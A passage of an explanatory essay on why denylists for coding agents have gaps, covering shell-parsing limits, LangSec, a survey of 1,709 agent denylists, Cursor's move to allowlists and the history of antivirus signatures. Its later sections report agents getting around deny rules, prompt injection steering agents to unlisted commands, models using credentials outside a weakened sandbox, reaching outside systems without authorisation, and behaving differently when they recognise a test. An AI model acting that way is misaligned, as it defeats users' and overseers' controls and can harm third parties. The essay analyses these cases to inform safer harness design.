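Aliases cause a worse problem. An alias is an abbreviation that the shell expands before it parses a line. Suppose a script runs a program and defines an alias one way if the program succeeds and another way if it fails. A later line that uses the alias may be a loop under one definition and a syntax error or an ordinary command under the other. To parse that line, a checker must know whether the program succeeded, which is undecidable in general. Jeannerod and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can even split every shell script into words correctly without running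 it. Parsing becomes decidable if scripts may define aliases only outside conditions and loops. Bash ignores aliases in scripts by default, so this matters less for most agents than it does in theory.

`eval` remains a problem for any static parser because it joins pieces of text while the script is running and executes the result as a command. The parser can read the pieces but often can't determine what command they will form.

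In practice, the parser built by Jeannerod and colleagues accepted 31,484 of 31,521 Debian scripts, or 99.88%. Only two aliases occurred in the whole collection, neither of them inside a condition or loop, and `eval` occurred 42 times in 30 scripts. Parsing shell scripts is another undecidable problem with mostly easy instances. But Debian's developers wrote these scripts to a common policy, and nobody was trying to confuse a parser. Jeannerod and colleagues also point out that accepting a script doesn't show that the parser found the right structure. In *Parsing [S]hell* (2018), Régis-Gianas and Treinen presented a later version called Morbig and said they did not trust it yet.

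A harness has a harder job than Morbig because it must match the behavior of a particular shell as well as the standard. Bash's parser uses an entirely different grammar from the standard's, plus about 5,000 lines of code to handle irregularities. Dash, a smaller shell, has a handwritten parser of about 1,600 lines. *ShellFuzzer* (2024), a paper on testing shells, notes that each shell typically adds its own variants and extensions to the POSIX core, so a checker that reads commands correctly for one shell may misread them for another. Even *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019), a project to define the shell's meaning mathematically, left parsing out of its scope.

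Even a correct parse can leave out facts that a rule needs. The Debian scripts contain 3,564 `for` loops, which repeat commands for each item in a list. Jeannerod and colleagues found that the list was visible in the script for at least 59% of these loops. The other lists may depend on variables, another command's output or which files exist when the script runs. A parser can find an `rm` command inside such a loop but can't always tell which files it will delete.

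### Two principles, and the case against Postel's law

The first design principle Sassaman and colleagues draw from the theory is to allow only as much computational power as the task requires. If messages never need nested structure, the format should not permit it, and the parser should be no more powerful than the format demands. They reason that an attacker controls a program through its input, so a richer input language gives the attacker more ways to do so. They regard computing power as a privilege that designers should grant as sparingly as access to files.

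The second principle is that programs that exchange data need equivalent parsers. Sassaman and colleagues advise designers to use only deterministic context-free languages wherever security depends on this equivalence, because nobody can check it in general for more complex languages. Avoiding parsing altogether is better still, because two programs cannot disagree about structure that neither has to work out. Sassaman and colleagues cite Daniel Bernstein, the author of the mail program qmail, who recommended avoiding parsing after ten years of experience with qmail.

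Both principles conflict with Postel's law, the famous advice to be conservative in what you send but "liberal in what you accept from others". Jon Postel gave this advice to programmers in a specification of TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. It allowed imperfect programs to work together, which was valuable when people were building a network out of many independent systems. But a program that accepts malformed input has to guess what the sender meant, and different programs guess differently. Tolerance also preserves mistakes. Sassaman and colleagues mention web servers that implemented an encryption protocol incorrectly to work with Internet Explorer.

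In 2025, the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software, had to choose between tolerance and strictness in handling ZIP archives, the format of many of its packages. *Slippery ZIPs and Sticky Tar-Pits* (Larson, 2025) explains that the ZIP format dates from a time when a large archive might occupy several floppy disks. A program could change an archive's contents by adding new records at the end instead of rewriting the whole archive. An archive also describes its files twice, in a header before each file and in a central directory at the end. These descriptions can contradict each other, and the same file name can occur more than once.

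The Python installer uv unpacked some archives differently from other Python tools, so a scanner could inspect one set of files while uv installed another. Astral, which develops uv, fixed the problem in version 0.8.6. Its *uv security advisory* attributes the fault to ambiguity in the ZIP format and warns that other installers may need similar repairs.

PyPI now rejects ambiguous archives instead of relying on every tool to read them the same way. According to PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025), it rejects an archive if the two descriptions differ, a file name is duplicated, or extra data follows the end. Before the change, its staff examined the 15,000 most downloaded projects. Of the 13,468 that published packages in this format, only eight had any problem, and four of those had merely omitted a file from a separate list of contents. PyPI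 found no evidence that anyone had used the site to exploit differences in how tools read archives.

Strictness caused PyPI few problems because legitimate packages hardly ever used the ambiguous features. It can cause more elsewhere. Larson reports that in a comparison of ZIP parsers, the one with the fewest differentials achieved this by refusing some archives that others accept. Every upload also had to pass through PyPI, so it could measure the effect of a new rule and then enforce it for everyone. An agent's harness is a single gate too, but shell commands routinely use the features that make them hard to parse.

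### Tool calls and the commands inside them

von Hippel and Miyazono, in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (2025), apply this approach to language models. They focus on two features: structured outputs, where a model must produce data in a set format, and tool calls. At Maitai, a company that hosts language models, 21.2% of customers' requests involved structured outputs and 32.7% involved tool calls. Von Hippel and Miyazono argue that developers are writing parsers for this material piecemeal, without considering how each new feature affects security. Their evidence on that point is thin. Only one of the five start-up founders they surveyed had written a custom parser, and they call the survey anecdotal.

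Their argument is stronger for what happens after the harness has parsed the tool call. In one kind of attack they describe, an application runs whatever database query the model writes, instead of requiring the query to belong to a safe, predefined part of the query language. Coding agents face the same problem with shell commands. A tool call often arrives as JSON, a common text format for data. Lucas and colleagues place JSON in a subclass of the deterministic context-free languages, so in theory it satisfies both LangSec principles. But a JSON parser treats the shell command inside the call as a string of characters, so the harness can parse the JSON correctly and still misread the command.

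Designers can also make the inner layer simpler. At the 2026 workshop, Hugo O'Connor presented a language for messages between agents that stays deterministic context-free even when agents add vocabulary to it. The safety rules for those additions have computer-checked proofs. Tool calls constrained in advance by a grammar follow the same idea. An agent that must use an ordinary shell needs another way to handle commands that its harness cannot parse.

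In Manual mode, Claude Code asks a person about any command that it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters, which is more than its analysis handles. It also asks when a command changes certain variables, even if the rest of the command only reads files. These include `PATH`, which lists where the shell looks for programs, and `IFS`, which affects how the shell splits text into words. If a command changes folders and redirects its output to a file, Claude Code asks when it can't determine which folder the file will be in.

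This is close to what LangSec recommends, because Claude Code prompts the user instead of guessing when it detects uncertainty about how to parse a command. But if its parser and the shell's both succeed and find different structures, Claude Code detects no uncertainty and has no reason to prompt the user.

The person who answers also interprets the text, and may read it differently from the machine. Von Hippel and Miyazono describe a published attack in which invisible characters in an agent's configuration files led it to generate harmful code, though a person reading the same files would have seen nothing unusual.

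Von Hippel and Miyazono go too far when they call the security of AI systems inherently a language-theoretic problem. Their list of possible abuses includes an agent that sends phishing emails, which can be well formed and have a structure that every parser agrees on. They also want systems to enforce policies such as "this tool never deletes data". That policy concerns effects, and if the tool runs arbitrary programs, Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether a program will comply, however well the harness parses the request.

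### What is proved and what is conjectured

The entries in the table of language classes are theorems, but LangSec's claim about insecurity is a hypothesis, which Sassaman and colleagues introduce with "we posit". They hold that making inputs simple to parse would greatly improve security, and that a system whose inputs are not simple to parse cannot in practice be made secure. No theorem about grammars implies this. Undecidability guarantees that any checker makes some mistakes, but an attacker may not be able to exploit them.

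The theorems also do not strictly apply to many real formats. Lucas and colleagues observe that most practical formats are technically finite, because the fields that give the data's length have a maximum value. A finite language is regular, and a computer could in principle check each input against a list of all valid inputs, although the list would have more entries than there are atoms in the universe. The classes are therefore a guide to how hard a format is to handle, not a strict boundary between formats that can and cannot be secured.

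Sassaman and colleagues sometimes conflate checking an input's syntax with predicting what it will do when it runs. They write that validation became hopeless for SQL, the standard language for database queries, once a new feature made it Turing-complete, meaning that a query could express any computation. But Turing-completeness concerns what a query can compute when it runs. A parser can still determine whether the query is well formed, as compilers do for programs in other Turing-complete languages. Lucas and colleagues make this distinction for PDF documents, which can contain JavaScript programs. Checking the syntax of such a program is tractable, but whether it will run without an error is undecidable. Similarly, a simpler syntax can help a harness determine a script's structure, but not its effect.

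Even the certificate case only partly supports the hypothesis. X.509 relies on a notation called ASN.1, which Sassaman and colleagues say requires a context-sensitive parser. Lucas and colleagues place it in a smaller class of languages that can be parsed in time proportional to the length of the input. The programs that disagreed about certificates with several names did so because they made different choices about which name counted, not because the computation was hard. Sassaman and colleagues partly blame the way the specification was written, which forced programmers to write their parsers by hand. Ali and colleagues describe a similar fault in Apple's iOS, where at least four parsers for the same format disagreed about what counted as a comment, even though comments are easy to recognise. As a result, an app could grant itself permissions it should not have had. In both cases, having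 several independent parsers seems to have mattered more than the complexity of the language.

Ali and colleagues sort ten vulnerabilities from the summer of 2020 into types that LangSec can explain. They chose these cases to illustrate the approach, so the set is little evidence of what share of all vulnerabilities it would prevent. Some of the cases also show its limits. For example, one photograph made certain Android phones restart endlessly when a user set it as the background. The image file was valid, so a parser that enforced the official grammar would have accepted it. Ali and colleagues add that LangSec prevents several common kinds of memory error only when malformed input triggers them, and that, as far as they know, few developers had adopted it. The hypothesis needs a comparison of how often formats from different language classes lead to vulnerabilities, but neither Ali and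 colleagues nor Sassaman and colleagues make one.

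## How incomplete are the denylists people write, and who finds the gaps?

Many denylists have gaps because nobody wrote a rule for another program that can do the same thing as a blocked one. How common these gaps are depends on the lists people actually write, so it can't be worked out from theory. Chen and Lin checked 1,709 denylists on a test machine to find which other commands could do what each list was meant to prevent.

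### What Chen and Lin measured

The 1,709 lists come from GitHub, where programmers share code and many projects store their agent's settings alongside it. The lists contain 13,332 rules, about eight per list, and restrict three coding agents: Claude Code (1,000 lists), Codex (136) and the open-source OpenCode (573). Chen and Lin found 24,453 projects with Claude Code denylists and randomly sampled 1,000. Most of the projects are obscure, and only 80 of the 1,709 lists belong to projects with 100 or more stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks and a rough measure of popularity.

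Chen and Lin had to infer the purpose of each denylist because it isn't written in the list. If a list blocks at least one command that performs an operation, they assume that its author wanted to prevent that operation. For example, one project's list has six rules that each stop a different common program from displaying files that hold an application's environment settings, so its author presumably wanted to stop the agent from displaying those files.

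The study covers seven operations on files: reading (meaning printing the contents), writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions, and changing the owner or group. Chen and Lin ran each command in a sandbox on a Debian machine with its standard tools and looked at the result. To test reading, they put a random marker in a file and checked whether it appeared in the output. To test deletion, they checked whether the file was gone. A list *fully blocks* an operation if it blocks every command on the machine that can perform that operation, which amounts to completeness for single commands on one machine.

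Most denylists that tried to block an operation left at least one command that could still perform it. The share with such a gap ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation.

Popular projects, those with at least 1,000 stars, had the lowest rate of incomplete lists for four of the seven operations, but there were only 11 such projects. The rate stayed above 44.4% in every group when Chen and Lin split the lists by popularity, and above 46.2% when they split them by agent.

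Denylists written by experts have gaps too. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of programs that can run other code. A user's allow rule cannot silently approve a command on this list, and the reviewing model has to look at it. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard utility that can also run arbitrary code and comes with all the common versions of Linux, and they reported this to Anthropic. The omission should matter only to users whose allow rules cover that utility, because the built-in list exists to override such rules.

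### How many rules would close the gaps?

Chen and Lin also counted how many more commands each list would have to block before it fully blocked an operation:

| Operation | Fewest | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Writing | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Creating | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Deleting | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copying | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Changing permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Changing owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

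Blocking file reads requires the most additions, probably because so many programs that work on a file can also display its contents. To close every gap for all the operations a list blocks, its author would have to add 180 commands on average and up to 603.

A list meant to prevent deletion would need about 54 more commands on this machine. Someone could compile them in an afternoon, but the longer list would also block a lot of harmless work, because many of these programs have everyday uses that delete nothing.

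A complete denylist is much easier to write for changing permissions. The average list needs only three more rules, and few people would miss the commands those rules block. The difficulty therefore depends a great deal on the effect the author wants to prevent, and an author who cares about one narrow effect may get close to a complete list. That coverage would last only until someone installs new software, which coding agents do routinely.

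### Why the rates are a lower bound, and of what

Chen and Lin call their rates a lower bound. They confirmed each gap by running the command and seeing its effect, but their search could have missed others. They deliberately counted only commands that perform the operation without help from other commands, and they excluded network operations such as sending data to another computer. They also assumed that the harness applies its rules without error, so any parser differential would add to the total.

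The rates are a lower bound on how many lists block one command that performs an operation but allow another that can perform it. The share of lists that fail to do what their writers intended could be lower than these rates. For example, someone might forbid a download program only to keep the agent off the network. Because the program also saves files, this method could treat the list as an attempt to prevent writing and count every other program that writes files as a gap. Chen and Lin accept that only in-depth interviews would establish what the writers intended. They defend their method by arguing that people keep their lists short and would not entirely forget an operation they wanted to block. This seems right for the six-rule list, where every rule has the same effect, but less so for a rule that blocks a program with many functions.

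A list also counts as incomplete whether agents run the missing command every day or have never run it. The rates therefore don't measure how often an agent would get past a list in ordinary work.

### Why authors miss commands

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the gaps. The first is that people do not list programs they have never heard of. Chen and Lin measured how well known a command is by its rank in Debian's Popularity Contest, a survey of the software that Debian users have installed. For most operations, less popular commands were more likely to be gaps, most strongly for reading, writing and creating files. The paper contradicts itself about deletion, reporting in one place that popularity made essentially no difference and in another that the relation held for all seven operations.

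The test may not measure ignorance very well. Chen and Lin count a command as a gap if it gets past "any" denylist. If that means at least one list, nearly every command that can perform the operation will qualify, however well known, because someone will have left it out. The result would then mostly show which commands can perform the operation, not which ones people forget. A better test would compare how often people omit rare and common commands that can do the same thing.

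The second explanation is versatility. List authors may deliberately leave out a program with several functions because it is too useful to forbid. Chen and Lin found that the 35 commands that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for the 109 commands that could perform only one. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.006), but the effect is small on the scale that Chen and Lin quote (Cliff's δ = 0.30). If we pick one command at random from each group, the versatile one is 30 percentage points more likely to get past more lists than to get past fewer.

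Even this result has a simpler explanation. A command that can both copy and delete files can be missing from lists against copying and from lists against deletion, so it would get past more lists even if no author had left it out on purpose. The comparison covers only 144 commands, although reading alone required more than 200 additions. Chen and Lin do not explain the difference.

Chen and Lin rejected the third explanation, that denylist authors overlook commands whose ability to do harm is hidden behind some other purpose. They tested it using TLDR pages, which are short, volunteer-written summaries of each command's common uses. Among commands whose summary mentions the operation, 40.1% were gaps, compared with 5.7% of the others. For reading, the figures were 45.0% and 15.3%. They conclude that most of the missing commands are openly documented.

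That conclusion also requires knowing the sizes of the two groups. If 100 commands had summaries that mention reading and 1,000 did not, these percentages would give 45 gaps that the summaries reveal and 153 that they do not. The percentages do show that an author who read the summaries would find many of the missing commands but not all of them, because for every operation some of the missing commands had summaries that did not mention it.

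An author may leave a program off a denylist because they have never heard of it, or because it has many uses and the agent needs it for some of them. In the first case, the author can learn about the program or copy a longer list from somebody else. In the second, copying a list doesn't help, because the author knows what the program can do but needs the agent to use it.

### Cursor withdraws its denylist

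Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has an auto-run setting that lets the agent run commands without asking. Users could once list commands to exclude from auto-run, but Cursor's *Changelog* lists the removal of this denylist "in favor of allowlists" as a security improvement in version 1.3. That version dates from July 2025, according to *Executes commands without permission*, a bug report in which a user called positron complains that the agent deleted a file without authorisation. The reply on Cursor's forum mentions that the company is phasing the denylist out.

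Some users missed having the denylist. In the forum thread *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?*, one wanted the agent to ask every time before it deleted files or formatted a disk, but to run harmless commands such as `ls` without asking. Another wrote that the agent could now delete a folder without anyone pressing a button, and that this did not feel safe. Both were thinking of a few alarming commands, as most people do when they write a denylist.

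Cursor gave up matching commands against forbidden patterns, but it has since restored some of the control users wanted over actions that worry them. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a protection that stops the agent from deleting files automatically. Users can also write instructions in plain English, for example that every command for Amazon's cloud needs approval, and a second model takes them into account when it reviews the agent's actions.

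Cursor makes only modest claims about what replaced its denylist. In 2025 it wrote that it did not consider its allowlist a security control either, because an agent might get around this "best effort system". Cursor's *Agent Security* now describes all its run modes, including the one with a reviewing model, as guardrails, not a hard boundary.

### Careless agents and misled agents

Whether a gap matters depends on how an agent comes to use it. A careless agent might delete the wrong folder because it has misunderstood the task. It will use its usual command because it isn't looking for a way around the list. A short list of the usual commands will stop most such accidents if agents have the same habits as the people who write the lists. If Chen and Lin are right that the gaps are concentrated among less popular commands, denylists work better against carelessness than one would expect from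 the rates of 69.0% to 98.6%. Measuring this directly would require weighting each gap by how often agents run the command, and nobody seems to have done that.

An attacker can also mislead a coding agent by hiding instructions in the web pages, documentation or other people's code that it reads, a technique known as prompt injection. Chen and Lin's threat model assumes that such an attacker can dictate the commands the agent proposes and knows the whole denylist. The second assumption is realistic because many projects publish their lists with their code, which is how Chen and Lin collected them. The attacker can therefore search for gaps in advance. They need only one gap, even if agents hardly ever run the missing command on their own, so the right figure for this case is the share of lists with at least one gap.

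The remaining possibility is an agent that nobody has misled, but that treats a refusal as an obstacle to finishing its task. Agents are meant to be persistent to some degree, and users usually want this, since an agent that gave up at the first refusal would be of little use. Cursor explains that when its reviewing model blocks an action, the agent can try another approach or ask the user for approval. The other approach may be harmless, or it may produce the forbidden effect in a different way.

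### The nearest unblocked strategy

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, described this possibility years before coding agents existed. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, considers an AI system that chooses whichever action best meets some criterion. If its designers penalise that action, the system will choose the next best, which may be a very similar action that just escapes the penalty.

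The essay's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedules, and it starts researching a new one. They penalise giving people drugs at all, and it considers paying humans to do so. After each correction the AI behaves well for a while, until it becomes more capable and gains new options.

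A denylist limits what the agent can do, while these penalties change what it prefers, but the same logic applies. As before, *F* contains the forbidden actions and *B* the blocked ones. Let *u*(*a*) measure how well action *a* serves the agent's goal, and suppose the agent always takes the unblocked action with the highest *u*. It will then produce the forbidden effect whenever the best action in *F* but outside *B* scores higher than the best action outside both.

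Suppose an agent needs disk space to run some tests. It could delete old files outside the project, which the user has forbidden, or clear temporary files inside it. Even many gaps in the denylist will do no harm if clearing the temporary files is easier and frees enough space, but if only the forbidden deletion frees enough, a single gap is enough for the agent to go ahead with it. A user can therefore make an incomplete denylist safer without adding rules, by giving the agent an acceptable way to finish its task.

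Arbital gives three conditions under which the problem should be expected:

1. The system selects actions for their consequences, or carries out some other search that can find a similar action when the first is blocked.
2. The domain is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the similar actions. Noughts and crosses is not rich in this sense, because one can go through every square.
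3. The designers cannot specify exactly what they value. In chess they can, because the rules define a win.

The shell clearly meets the second condition. Chen and Lin found dozens of ways to delete a file with a single command on a plain machine, and an agent that can write scripts has infinitely many. The third condition is only partly met. "Delete nothing outside the project folder" precisely describes an effect, but it is hard to recognise that effect from the text of a command. For vaguer rules, such as "do nothing that would annoy my colleagues", the condition is fully met.

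The first condition is the doubtful one. In support, the essay gives the example of businesses, which often respond to a ban on a profitable practice by adopting a close variant that obeys the letter of the law, although it also says that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for algorithms. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the concern was basically sensible but was an argument against only one way of building AI. He thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build a system to maximise some quantity while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because that approach "looks totally doomed". He thought sensible designers would avoid explicit maximisation altogether.

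The essay's author thought the disagreement with Christiano was about whether advanced agents will search a rich space of options for the one that maximises something. Christiano had in mind agents that choose actions a human overseer would approve of, but the author expected that even these would turn out to be maximising something once somebody worked out the details. The author also agreed to clarify in the essay that the argument depends on this kind of search.

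Both seem partly right about today's coding agents. Tens of thousands of projects now use an ad hoc list to rule out bad solutions for a system that pursues goals, which is roughly what Christiano thought nobody would do. But these systems are language models, which have learned a good deal about what people want and do not maximise an explicit quantity. They may understand that a rule against one way of deleting a folder is also a reason not to delete it another way, but whether they act on that understanding is an empirical question.

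### What agents do after a refusal

In *Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026), a user describes an agent that met a deny rule, made the same changes by another route and openly said so. This matches the essay's prediction, though the agent deceived no one and the circumstances were unusual. The rule had misfired and was blocking the folder where the user wanted the work done, and the user had told the agent to carry on after the first refusal. The agent was therefore doing what the user wanted despite a faulty rule. It later acknowledged that it should have asked first, which is fair, since it could not have known that every such rule was a mistake.

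Developers have reported more serious conduct, though the evidence fits the argument less closely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise by a British government institute in which Claude Mythos 5 pursued its goal beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. However, an intended scope is different from a rule that refuses a particular action. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that had wrongly told them they were in a simulation. Because the models believed nothing was real, these cases are weak evidence of what they would do if they knew an action was forbidden.

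Incidents as serious as these four appear to be rare. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no others of similar or worse severity, although the scan did not cover the British exercise. The scan looked for signs of internet access, so it would not have detected an agent working around a deny rule on its own machine. Because of the disclosures, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1.

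The best evidence on whether models use the gaps they find comes from a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The result applies beyond the few organisations with access to Mythos, because the generally available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

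This counts against the simplest version of the argument, that more capable agents get around more restrictions. Mythos 5.2 is the more capable model, yet it went through the gaps less than a tenth as often. Training evidently has a large effect on whether a model exploits a gap. The 39% figure also shows that Arbital's concern was justified for at least one powerful model, which was in use earlier the same year.

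Part of the improvement could be an effect of testing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) raises the concern that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during a separate set of behavioural audits and found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox despite showing less awareness in the audits, so the difference in awareness does not seem to have mattered much there. But both models may have behaved better than they would have outside a test.

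Even at face value, 3.1% is not negligible for an agent that works all day. If an agent met 100 situations like those in the test, each with an independent 3.1% chance, it would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.969^100) of using at least one gap. Such situations are far rarer in ordinary work than in a test designed to create them, so the real daily risk must be much lower, but nobody has published how much lower. The improvement also applies only to what a model does on its own initiative. If an attacker has already chosen a command that the list omits, safety depends on whether the model recognises the attacker's text as an attack, which the sandbox test did not measure.

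## What happened to antivirus signatures?

Antivirus companies have maintained denylists since the 1980s, with far more staff and data than any project that writes rules for a coding agent. Each entry is a signature, a pattern the software uses to recognise a known malicious file. By 2009 Symantec, which made Norton AntiVirus, was writing thousands of signatures a day and still falling behind.

### From a sample to an update

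A signature starts from a copy of the malicious file, which the industry calls a sample. It then takes several steps to protect anyone:

1. A suspicious file reaches the company. In its threat report for 2009, Symantec (2010) writes that it gathered information from more than 133 million computers running its products, and that customers could have their machines report threats automatically.
2. An analyst or an automated system examines the file and decides whether it is malicious. Krebs on Security (2014) recalls that around 1999 most antivirus companies had a couple of people in a laboratory doing this.
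3. The company chooses a pattern that identifies the file. A hash, which is a short code computed from the whole file, matches only exact copies. A distinctive stretch of the program's code can also match later versions, but it might turn up in a harmless program too.
4. The company sends the signature to its customers' machines in an update.
5. The software on each machine compares files with its signatures, either when a program opens them or during a scan of the disk.

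Antivirus software cannot recognise a new threat by its signature until an update adds that signature. Krebs on Security put this delay at roughly 12 to 24 hours for malicious email attachments, and said there was "an excellent chance" that any given antivirus product would miss them during that time.

The period can be much longer for a threat aimed at a single victim, because the antivirus company may never receive a sample. Dice Insights' *Symantec Pushes Back Against New York Times Hacking Report* (2013) describes how hackers installed 45 pieces of malicious software at the newspaper. Its Symantec software caught one, probably because few other customers, if any, had encountered the other 44.

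### From thousands of signatures to millions

Symantec published the number of new signatures it wrote each year:

| Year | New signatures | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 20,254 | 55 |
| 2003 | 19,159 | 52 |
| 2004 | 74,981 | 205 |
| 2005 | 113,081 | 310 |
| 2006 | 167,069 | 458 |
| 2007 | 708,742 | 1,940 |
| 2008 | 1,691,323 | 4,620 |
| 2009 | 2,895,802 | 7,930 |

Symantec had written 5,724,106 signatures by the end of 2009, about half of them in that year alone. The same figures imply that it had written only about 34,000 before 2002.

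Symantec concluded that signatures were lagging behind new threats. According to Help Net Security's *100 potential attacks per second blocked in 2009*, the company identified more than 240 million distinct new malicious programs in 2009, about 83 for every new signature. One signature can match many files, so this does not mean that 82 of every 83 programs escaped, but Symantec clearly could not write a signature for each file.

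The number of files had grown rapidly because copies of the same malicious program no longer looked alike. Some viruses rewrite their own code as they spread, and Spinellis's theorem is about viruses of this general kind. By 2009 criminals could also have a server do the rewriting, so that each victim downloaded a different file and a hash of one victim's copy would not match the next victim's. Symantec calls this technique server-side polymorphism. Krebs on Security describes an industry of paid services that repeatedly disguised a malicious program until no antivirus product on the market recognised it.

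More recent counts are just as large. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports an average of 500,000 malicious files a day from November 2024 to October 2025, 7% more than the year before. *Malware*, a page by the German test laboratory AV-TEST, reports over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. These numbers are a poor guide to the danger. AV-TEST was already showing the same 450,000 in April 2022, so it is a standing round number rather than a current measurement. Kaspersky's figure comes to about 180 million files a year, fewer than Symantec's 240 million in 2009, which suggests that the companies count different things. AV-TEST adds that many samples are active only briefly and that few pose a permanent threat.

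### Looking at more than the file's text

Antivirus companies responded by adding methods that do not need a sample of the particular file:

- **Heuristics** flag a file that has features common among malicious programs, even if nobody has seen that file before.
- **Behaviour monitoring** watches a program as it runs and stops it if it attempts changes typical of malicious software.
- **File reputation** considers how many other computers have the file and how long it has been around.
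- **Machine learning** trains a model on known malicious and harmless files and uses it to judge new ones.

Antivirus companies probably came to depend more on heuristics and behaviour blocking in the 2000s, rather than inventing them then. Krebs on Security presents heuristics as the industry's answer to the growing volume of malicious software after about 1999. A commenter signing as kurt wismer replied that heuristics were over 20 years old by 2014, and that the first antivirus program had blocked suspicious behaviour instead of scanning for signatures.

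Reputation works well against files that change with every copy, because a file that exists on only one computer is suspicious. Symantec reports that about 57% of the threats its reputation system stopped in 2009 were singletons, meaning files seen on a single machine. A signature for one of these files would have protected nobody else. The percentage doesn't measure how common singletons were among all threats, since a system that flags rare files will catch a lot of them.

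These methods also sometimes flag harmless programs, which a hash hardly ever does. A small company's newly released program is as rare as a newly disguised virus, and a harmless installer may change the same settings as a malicious one. Cohen's theorem applies to heuristics and trained models as much as to signatures, so no improvement will eliminate all their errors.

### Ranum's case against "enumerating badness"

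Marcus Ranum, who designed early firewalls, thought the companies were listing the wrong things. Schneier on Security (2005) recommended his essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* in September 2005, and SamT (2010), in *Easy Read*, later reposted the text to a mailing list. One of the six ideas is "enumerating badness", which means listing everything known to be bad in order to block it.

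Ranum traces "enumerating badness", the habit of listing known threats and blocking them, to a time when there were only about 15 well-known ways to break into a network and an administrator could think about each one. Ranum argues that from around 1992, bad programs vastly outnumbered good ones. A typical antivirus product knew of more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs. Keeping track of those 30 and refusing to run anything else would stop viruses and spyware, including ones that nobody had discovered yet. Needing regular signature updates is a symptom of enumerating badness, which Ranum regards as a special case of a broader mistake, "default permit", in which a system allows whatever it has no reason to refuse.

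The essay supports this with two cases from Ranum's own work. A client with a banking website wanted to divert known attacks. Ranum persuaded the client to list every correctly formed address on the site instead, and to send all other requests to a separate locked-down server. Ranum says the site held up well. In 1994 Ranum wrote a program to search a firewall's logs for trouble. The first version looked for entries known to be bad. The second discarded entries known to be uninteresting and reported the rest, and it found faults that Ranum would never have thought to look for.

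Comparing 75,000 with 30 is less fair than it looks, because the first number counts the whole world's viruses and the second counts the programs on one computer. An antivirus company would have to list the legitimate programs of all its customers, and that set is open-ended too. Ranum wants each owner to make a list instead. When executives objected that their networks were too complicated, Ranum asked how they could call themselves technology officers without knowing what their technology was doing. The criticism is fair, but it does not show that the list would be short. Miessler, in *Markus Ranum an idealist to a fault*, had "major issues" with the essay but thought that listing what is good was a great idea.

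Ranum's argument grew stronger over the next few years. By 2009 Symantec alone had 5.7 million signatures, and the number of programs on an ordinary computer had probably not grown nearly as much.

### What Symantec meant by "dead"

In May 2014 Brian Dye, Symantec's senior vice president for information security, told *The Wall Street Journal* that antivirus "is dead" and added, "We don't think of antivirus as a moneymaker in any way." He then explained the remark to Hackett (2014), in *No, anti-virus software isn’t dead (yet)*, saying that antivirus alone was not enough and that "the era of antivirus-only is over".

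Symantec continued to sell antivirus software, which still brought in more than 40% of its revenue. But the company's revenue was falling, and competitors were selling services that detect intruders already inside a network and limit the damage. Within a week of the remark, Symantec announced two such services of its own. Vinnie Liu, a security consultant, told Hackett that only the revenue and growth prospects of antivirus were dead.

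Dye also estimated that antivirus caught about 45% of attacks. PBS also cites a finding by the Dutch company RedSocks that antivirus software missed more than 25% of malicious files in the first three months of 2014. Both figures can be true, since a single attack can involve many files or none. But neither is strong evidence, because Dye was launching an alternative to antivirus and RedSocks sells malware detection.

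### Blocking too much and updating too fast

A company can shorten the period without a signature by sending updates sooner, but then it has less time to test them. In a case of over-blocking on 21 April 2010, McAfee released a signature that matched `svchost.exe`, an essential part of Windows XP. The antivirus software treated the file as a virus, and many of the affected computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection.

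CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 did more damage without misidentifying any file. It crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). The company's security software, Falcon, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike sends Falcon frequent updates containing patterns of suspicious behaviour, which Falcon matches with regular expressions. These updates are data, so CrowdStrike can respond to a new threat without changing the program.

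CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these patterns caused the crash:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of pattern for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values.
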